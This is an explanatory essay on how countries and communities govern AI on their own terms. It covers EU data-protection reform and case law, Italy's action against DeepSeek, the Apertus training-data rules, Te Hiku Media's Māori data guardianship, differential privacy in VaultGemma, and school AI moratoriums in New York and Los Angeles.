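Article 88bis could fail at several of these points, depending on what it means. Companies may already rely on legitimate interest to train AI in some cases, but they must identify that interest, show that they need the data to pursue it, and check that people's rights don't outweigh it. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities therefore called a new provision unnecessary, and said that a clause stating that companies "may" use this ground clarifies nothing. If the article only repeats existing law, it can't make Europe much more competitive. If it goes as far as noyb says, it might help companies more, but it would also seriously limit a right and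 need a strong justification.

Suppose noyb is right. Industrial competitiveness would probably pass as an aim, because the EU's treaties name it as a goal. The profits of particular companies are a weaker aim. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Google's search results that a search engine's economic interest couldn't by itself justify a serious interference with privacy.

The Commission would then need evidence that European AI developers are less competitive because they lack personal data, and not just because they lack money, chips or electricity. It would also have to answer Schrems's point that the companies with the most data are American. It could partly do so by noting that small European developers also train on text from the public web, much of which contains personal data, and that legal doubt may deter them more than it deters Google. But nobody has measured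 how much they would gain. The promised saving of five billion euros, about 11 euros for each person in the EU, is an estimate of reduced paperwork across the whole package, not of any improvement in European AI.

Necessity would be harder to prove. Governments could pay for computing power, help developers license data, or limit the article to material that people have deliberately published. Any of these would intrude less than opening up old private messages. In 2010 the Court struck down EU rules that put the names of farm-subsidy recipients online, because lawmakers hadn't properly considered less intrusive ways of informing the public. The omnibus is vulnerable to the same criticism because the Commission proposed it without a full impact assessment, which the data protection authorities regretted.

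The final balance depends on who bears the burden and who benefits. According to noyb, the article would cover people who have never used an AI product, and things they wrote decades ago. A right to object helps only those who hear about the training in time. The authorities note that removing personal data from a finished model can be technically difficult, so they want companies to tell people well before training starts.

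A narrower article could well pass judicial review. It might cover only published material, require several months' notice, and expire unless the Commission showed that European developers had benefited. Judges give lawmakers some leeway on complicated economic questions, though less when a law seriously interferes with privacy.

A government might say that national security, a weightier aim than competitiveness, is also at stake. In 2020 the Court accepted that a genuine and serious threat to national security could justify making phone and internet companies keep everyone's communications records, but only for a limited time and with independent review. A government that cited a permanent AI race would have trouble meeting those conditions.

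Lawsuits are a slow way to protect privacy. In 2006, the EU passed a law requiring companies to store phone and internet records, and the EU's Court of Justice struck it down only in 2014. A company that trained its AI models on personal data during a similar delay would keep the benefit, even if judges later decided it should never have had the data.

### Rights that governments may trade and rights they may not

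Data protection is a right that governments may limit to benefit other people. The GDPR's preamble says the right isn't absolute and has to be balanced against other rights. Individuals can also give up some of their own privacy, for example by letting a map application track them, but that is different from a government deciding for them that a company may have their data.

Other rights allow no balancing. The Charter's prohibitions of torture and slavery are absolute, and the European Convention on Human Rights doesn't let a state suspend them even in war. If a rival built better AI with forced labour, that would be no reason to do the same.

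Even when governments can limit a right, they must leave its core intact. In Schrems (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's electronic communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. A European government therefore couldn't justify reading everybody's messages by pointing out that China's surveillance gives Chinese developers useful data.

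The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a reasonably prosperous society may restrict basic liberties only for the sake of liberty, never to make people richer. On that view, competitiveness cannot justify restricting a basic liberty, however large the economic gain. European law is more permissive, but it requires a government to prove the gain.

Many digital rules are only means of protecting a right, and lawmakers can change them without giving up much. Companies now have 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities. The Council would allow 96 hours and require reports only when the risk to people is high, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The data protection authorities welcomed a longer deadline and a higher threshold, saying these would cut costs without weakening protection. Their chair, Anu Talus, supported cutting red tape,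 "but not at the expense of fundamental rights" (EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*).

It can be hard to tell which rules are mere paperwork. Companies find people's requests to see their own data a nuisance, and the Commission proposed making these requests easier to refuse. But Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights at work, as Turki notes in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), and researchers at the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights. The Council's more careful version would let a company call a request excessive if it can show that the person had "an abusive intention", which is close to what the authorities had recommended.

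### Making foreign suppliers follow local rules

A country with strict rules can apply them to products imported from rivals. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Companies that want to sell to the EU's 450 million people often find it easiest to follow European rules everywhere, which Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the remark within days.

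Italy tested this power on DeepSeek in January 2025, when the Chinese company's chatbot suddenly became popular. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what personal data DeepSeek collected, where it stored them and whether it used them to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient, ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores, but the website still worked for some people.

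Italy's order protected new users but didn't make DeepSeek comply. The same regulator had done better with OpenAI in 2023, when the company brought ChatGPT back after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to training. OpenAI wanted European customers and was prepared to change its product to keep them. DeepSeek's response to South Korea suggests it could also be persuaded. It suspended downloads there in February 2025 after the regulator raised concerns, then resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy.

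This power is weakest against companies that don't need the market. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photos of faces from the internet and sold a search tool to police forces. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it 20 million euros or more. Clearview has no office in the EU and said the authorities had no power over it.

Suppliers can also withhold products from a jurisdiction. Meta's licences for some of its Llama models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. If many developers did this with their best models, strict rules would put Europeans at a much greater disadvantage. Enforcement can be slow even against companies that stay in the market. Clubic reports that noyb's legal battle over Meta's data transfers to the US took ten years to produce a €1.2 billion fine.

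The Garante's order can't stop people from downloading DeepSeek's models and running them on their own computers. This hardly matters for privacy, since people who use a downloaded copy send no data to China. It matters more for safety, because the Garante can keep Italians' data away from a foreign company but can't make that company test a model before releasing it worldwide.

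## How can a country or community develop AI on its own terms?

A country that can't make foreign developers follow its rules can still choose which AI it uses, when it starts and what it builds itself. Few countries could stay at the frontier. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models rises about 3.5-fold a year, so a government that kept up would pay about 43 times as much per model after three years. But using abilities that AI already has gets cheaper every year, which makes waiting a serious option.

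### What a year's wait saves

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games such as chess fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

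Suppose a government wants AI to translate its whole archive, and the job would cost $1 million today. If costs fall at the average rate, the job would cost about $77,000 in a year, so the government should wait unless having the translations a year sooner is worth more than $923,000. Waiting saves more when the AI ability is newer. Costs fall by 66% a quarter at first, so the job would cost about $13,000 after a year. Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter, so a $1 million job would still cost about $210,000 after a year's wait.

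The calculation is different for a service that people use every day. If a translation service costs $1 million this year and is worth $1.5 million to its users, the government gains $500,000 by starting now, and it still pays the lower price next year. Falling prices are a good reason to avoid long contracts at today's rates, but not to delay a service that is already worth more than it costs.

A government shouldn't rely on the fall being exactly 13-fold when it sets its budget. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. A reader commented under their article that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors may be paying for part of the fall. Another expected the cost of checking AI's work to fall much more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another team's estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one maths test and only 3.2-fold for another.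 None of Epoch's five tests measures how well a model handles a small language, so a community that speaks one can't assume that waiting will bring it a cheap and usable tool.

A country can also use the wait to prepare. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that countries outside the frontier will gain from cheap AI only if they have the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use it. In the archive example, the government could spend the year scanning documents and training people to check translations.

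### The risk of being cut off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A ministry or hospital abroad that had built a service on one of them had no say in the decision. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* calls the episode a prominent example of a government blocking AI for political reasons. It also reports that Imanol Schlag, who helps lead a Swiss project to build a public AI model, cited the lack of guaranteed access to foreign AI as a reason for Switzerland to develop its own.

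Most users could get through a 19-day gap in access. A longer one during a trade dispute would do more damage. A supplier that knows its customers can't leave can also raise prices or change its terms. The cheapest protection is to keep a downloaded open-weight model ready, because nobody can recall a copy on the user's own computers. The best of these models are only a few months behind closed ones. The June order is therefore a strong reason to have a tested substitute, but a weaker reason to train a new model.

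But a downloaded model doesn't remove all dependence. Its developer may stop publishing new versions or change the licence, and usually doesn't reveal the training data. Building a model domestically doesn't remove all dependence either. The Swiss project trains on American chips, and in January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many Switzerland could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before it was due to take effect.

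### Apertus, a Swiss public model

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model, in September 2025. Through their joint project, the Swiss AI Initiative, they publish the training data and code as well as the finished models. Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 graphics processors. About 40% of the text was not in English.

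Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, set out four main rules for the data:

- *Consent.* Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to list which automated crawlers may not copy their pages. The team collected these files in January 2025 from up to two million of the largest sites, and removed everything the owners had blocked, including copies that others had made as far back as 2013. This cost about 8% of the English text and 4% of the rest.
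- *Personal data.* Software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers.
- *Toxic content.* In nine languages, the team removed the 5% of documents that a classifier scored as most toxic.
- *Memorisation.* During training, the team left about 2% of the tokens out of the scoring, so the model never practised predicting those exact words. This makes it hard for the model to recite a passage. To test the method, the team planted extracts from old books in the data, some of them 128 times, and found that it still strongly suppressed word-for-word recall.

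The rules have limits. The team treated text as usable if a site had no robots.txt file, and didn't check the files of smaller sites. It looked for personal information using patterns such as the @ in an email address, so a name, a home address or an illness described on a public page could stay in the data. Still, the team applied later objections to text it had already collected, which other developers rarely do.

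Apertus respects opt-outs, which leaves it with less training data, but doing so made little difference to average test scores in an experiment reported in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025). Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus, trained two small models of 1.5 billion parameters in the same way, one on an English data set and the other on the same data without the pages whose owners had opted out. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the data averaged 42.5% and the other averaged 42.8%.

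The second model's tiny advantage comes from one test, on which it scored 5.3 points higher. Without that test, it was 0.3 points behind. Fan and colleagues then also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, and the average score was 42.6%. They think the models learned the same facts from other pages, some of which had simply republished the articles. Removing the opted-out pages cut the share of documents containing a long passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* site by only about a quarter. Respecting opt-outs therefore had little effect on scores partly because the training data still contained copies of much of the blocked material.

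Excluding opted-out pages did reduce specialised knowledge. The model trained without them did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims altered to mislead it. When Fan and colleagues continued training on data that included blocked medical sites, medical knowledge improved noticeably. A country that wants AI for its doctors might therefore do better to buy licences from a few medical publishers than to drop its consent rule.

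These results may not hold for larger models. Models of this size score close to random guessing on several of the tests, so a difference would be hard to detect. More site owners may also have opted out since January 2025. The study compares two sets of web pages, so it doesn't measure any advantage that other developers get from pirated books.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus was the strongest fully open model on multilingual tests and sometimes beat open-weight models of the same size, which is a much lower bar than matching frontier models. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people downloaded it more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks made it less competitive. Given Fan and colleagues' results, opt-outs probably explain little of this, and a limited budget and a lack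 of user feedback are more likely causes. Since September 2026, people who choose Apertus in an assistant from the Swiss company Proton can agree to share their anonymised chats with the researchers.

People mostly use Apertus where confidentiality or local control matters more than having the best model. DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to an outside company. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, run it on their own computers to search the cantonal parliament's debates for changes in politicians' positions. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can also process images and sound. Version 2.0, due in 2027, will be the largest model the team can train on its own machines, and will focus on coding, maths and multi-step tasks. This plan is partly an attempt to catch up, but the team has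 chosen its own pace and kept its data public.

### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own AI because it wanted control over recordings of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Five Māori iwi (tribes) collectively own the organisation, according to a media release carried by RNZ, the country's public radio service. Te Hiku Media began broadcasting in 1990 and built an archive of native speakers. In 2018 it asked volunteers to read phrases aloud, and within ten days more than 2,500 people had recorded about 300 hours of speech.

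Te Hiku and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, used these recordings to create an automatic transcription service, which The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* calls the first of its kind. Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* reports that the service's speech recognition transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy, which means about one word in twelve is wrong if the figure counts words. Lee was writing for Nvidia, which has an interest in the result because Te Hiku used its software. Te Hiku has also made a synthetic Māori voice and a pronunciation app.

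Te Hiku considers itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, covers every partnership with an outside organisation and keeps authority over the data with Māori, according to the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Te Hiku also requires each product to benefit Māori. One agreement, described in the release carried by RNZ, prohibits rebroadcasting or reusing the recordings except as agreed and requires a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

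Te Hiku's licence is almost the opposite of the Swiss approach, which lets anyone use the data and code. Te Hiku's reason is that most Māori lack the computers and engineers to profit from open data, so a free release would mainly help large companies. The Swiss team publishes its data so that anyone can check what went into the model. That is a strong reason to release text that was already public, but a much weaker one to release recordings that elders made for their own community.

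Many Indigenous groups now express this view through the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- *Collective benefit.* The use of the data should benefit the people it came from.
- *Authority to control.* Those people decide who may use it and how.
- *Responsibility.* Whoever works with the data has to show how that work supports the community.
- *Ethics.* The community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses.

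The alliance wrote them partly in response to the FAIR principles, which ask researchers to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data can meet all four principles even if the people it describes have no say in its use.

CARE isn't law, and a licence binds only those who accept it. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, also transcribes Māori, and Te Hiku's staff publicly objected that OpenAI had trained it on recordings without the community's agreement. Te Hiku can't prevent such training, and it may lose users if a large company's tool becomes more accurate. Its advantages are its relationship with the speakers, its archive and its knowledge of dialects.

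This independence also relies on public money. The government is funding Te Hiku's main project, Papa Reo, from 2020 to about 2027. The project aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools. That would be hard to achieve by waiting, because cheap AI for English doesn't help a language that few developers work on.

### Training with a privacy guarantee

Apertus's rules make it less likely that a model will reveal somebody's data, but they don't guarantee anything. Differential privacy does provide a guarantee, and expresses it as a number. Imagine training a model twice, first on a data set D and then on D′, which is the same except that one piece of text is missing. Chance plays a part in training, so either run could produce many different models. The training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

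P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one text can change the odds of any result. The number δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance. If both were zero, the text would make no difference, and nobody could tell from the model whether it had been in the data.

Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion. If a result, such as the model correctly completing somebody's phone number, has a one-in-a-million chance without a particular text in the training data, its chance with that text is at most about 7.4 in a million, since e² is about 7.4.

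The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person, so it weakens quickly for someone who appears in many sequences. For ten sequences together, ε is 20 and the limit is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no real protection. VaultGemma can therefore still learn things that many pages repeat, which it must do to be useful.

Developers who train this way limit how far any one sequence can change the model at each step, then add random noise to the combined change. The noise hides each sequence's influence but also blurs what the model learns. *VaultGemma* (2025), the developers' paper, reports that private models are still less useful than ordinary ones but argues that developers can narrow the gap.

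*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares VaultGemma with two ordinary models, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The test breaks each answer into claims and measures how many are correct.

| Measure | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | VaultGemma (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics: average share of correct claims | 51.9% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
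| AI topics: answers at least half correct | 47% | 27% | 9% |
| Science topics: average share of correct claims | 50.4% | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Science topics: answers at least half correct | 27% | 10% | 10% |

On science, VaultGemma was no better than GPT-2, a model six years older, although it did much better on AI topics. When Google released VaultGemma, it estimated that private training was about five years behind non-private training. Privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma was trained on the data mixture of the previous generation, Gemma 2.

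A lag of about five years is too much for a general assistant, but a community doesn't always need to train the whole model privately. A hospital could take an open-weight model and use differential privacy only while adapting it to its own records. The VaultGemma paper warns that this can create a "false sense of security", because the original training data remains unprotected. That is a problem for the people in that data, but the hospital would still be protecting its own patients' records. The guarantee would also need to cover each patient rather than each sequence, since one patient's records may fill many sequences.

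Differential privacy doesn't ensure that people agreed to the use of their data. Te Hiku could train a model with a perfect privacy guarantee and still break its promise to speakers by selling the model to a company they distrusted.

### School districts that said no

A community can also choose not to adopt a technology. On 2 September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on students' use of generative AI. They did so even though Trump had signed an executive order in 2025 to bring AI into schools, partly to keep America ahead.

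New York City barred students through eighth grade (about age 14) from using generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. The rule affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It makes exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English and career programmes such as computer science. Teachers may still plan lessons with AI. Up to 50,000 high school students can try five approved tools under supervision, one of them for no more than 15 minutes a week, and all high school students get two lessons a year on AI and its risks.

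Mayor Zohran Mamdani said at a press conference that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger students, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). He also complained that the industry wants people to think AI in early education is inevitable. His remarks are a reply to the argument that a school must adopt AI because others will.

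Los Angeles went further and barred all students from using generative AI on the district's devices for the school year. But the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026) reports that senior administrators decided this on their own authority and members of the elected school board learned of it at a committee meeting. The administrators were trying to follow the spirit of the board's June vote to limit screen time. One member, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the ban but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board".

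The best objection to the ban is about fairness. In *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, Klein (2026) quotes Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs an education nonprofit and called New York's policy a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects richer children to learn AI at home while poor children fall behind. This is a serious worry if the ban lasts for years, but less so if it lasts one year, because a ten-year-old won't look for a job until the mid-2030s, when today's tools will be long out of date. His point also applies mainly to learning about AI, and schools can teach that without letting children use chatbots for homework.

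New York may struggle to learn much from its moratorium. Because the rule covers every younger student at once, the city can't compare their classes with similar ones that use AI, and its pilots involve only teenagers. The panel reviewing the policy could look at other districts, but their students and schools differ in many ways. Letting a few randomly chosen middle schools use one approved tool would have given better evidence, though some parents would have objected, as they did to the high school pilots.

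### How to decide

A community that wants to choose for itself could work through these steps before comparing itself with any rival:

1. *Agree on who decides.* The group should include the people who will live with the result, and it should decide before officials or suppliers act. Te Hiku's owners are the iwi whose language it records. In New York, the president of a parents' group complained that parents "were promised a voice and got a policy handed to them after the fact".
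2. *Define the use.* "Should we have AI?" is too broad to answer. "Should officials translate confidential letters with AI?" leads to practical questions about accuracy, cost and who can read the letters.
3. *Fix a few standards.* These are the conditions the community will keep whatever its rivals do, such as consent for recordings of elders or no surveillance of children. It should write them down before anyone demonstrates a product, and keep the list short. The number of minutes a student may spend with a tool can change as evidence arrives.
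4. *Compare all the options.* A community can do without AI, wait, rent a foreign model, download one, adapt one or train its own. For each option, it should ask what the job would cost now and in a year, and what would happen if the supplier disappeared for three weeks. Training a model makes most sense where nobody else will serve the need, as with a small language.
5. *Set a date for review and decide what evidence would change the decision.* New York's moratorium lasts one year, and a panel of students, teachers, parents and experts will publish recommendations for later years. A decision that rests on price needs a review about every six months, since costs fall by roughly 70% in that time. Some events should bring the review forward, such as a change in a supplier's terms, a leak of personal data or a new tool that meets the fixed standards.

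The fixed standards need to be slower and harder to change, such as by requiring a public vote or the consent of everyone who contributed data. Otherwise a group that wants to relax them can wait until a rival's new product is in the news. New York blocked ChatGPT on school networks soon after its release, then reversed course and set up an AI policy office, and has now reversed again under a new mayor. If the city published its reason and evidence for each change, parents could better judge whether the next reversal responds to what happened in classrooms or only to what other districts are doing.
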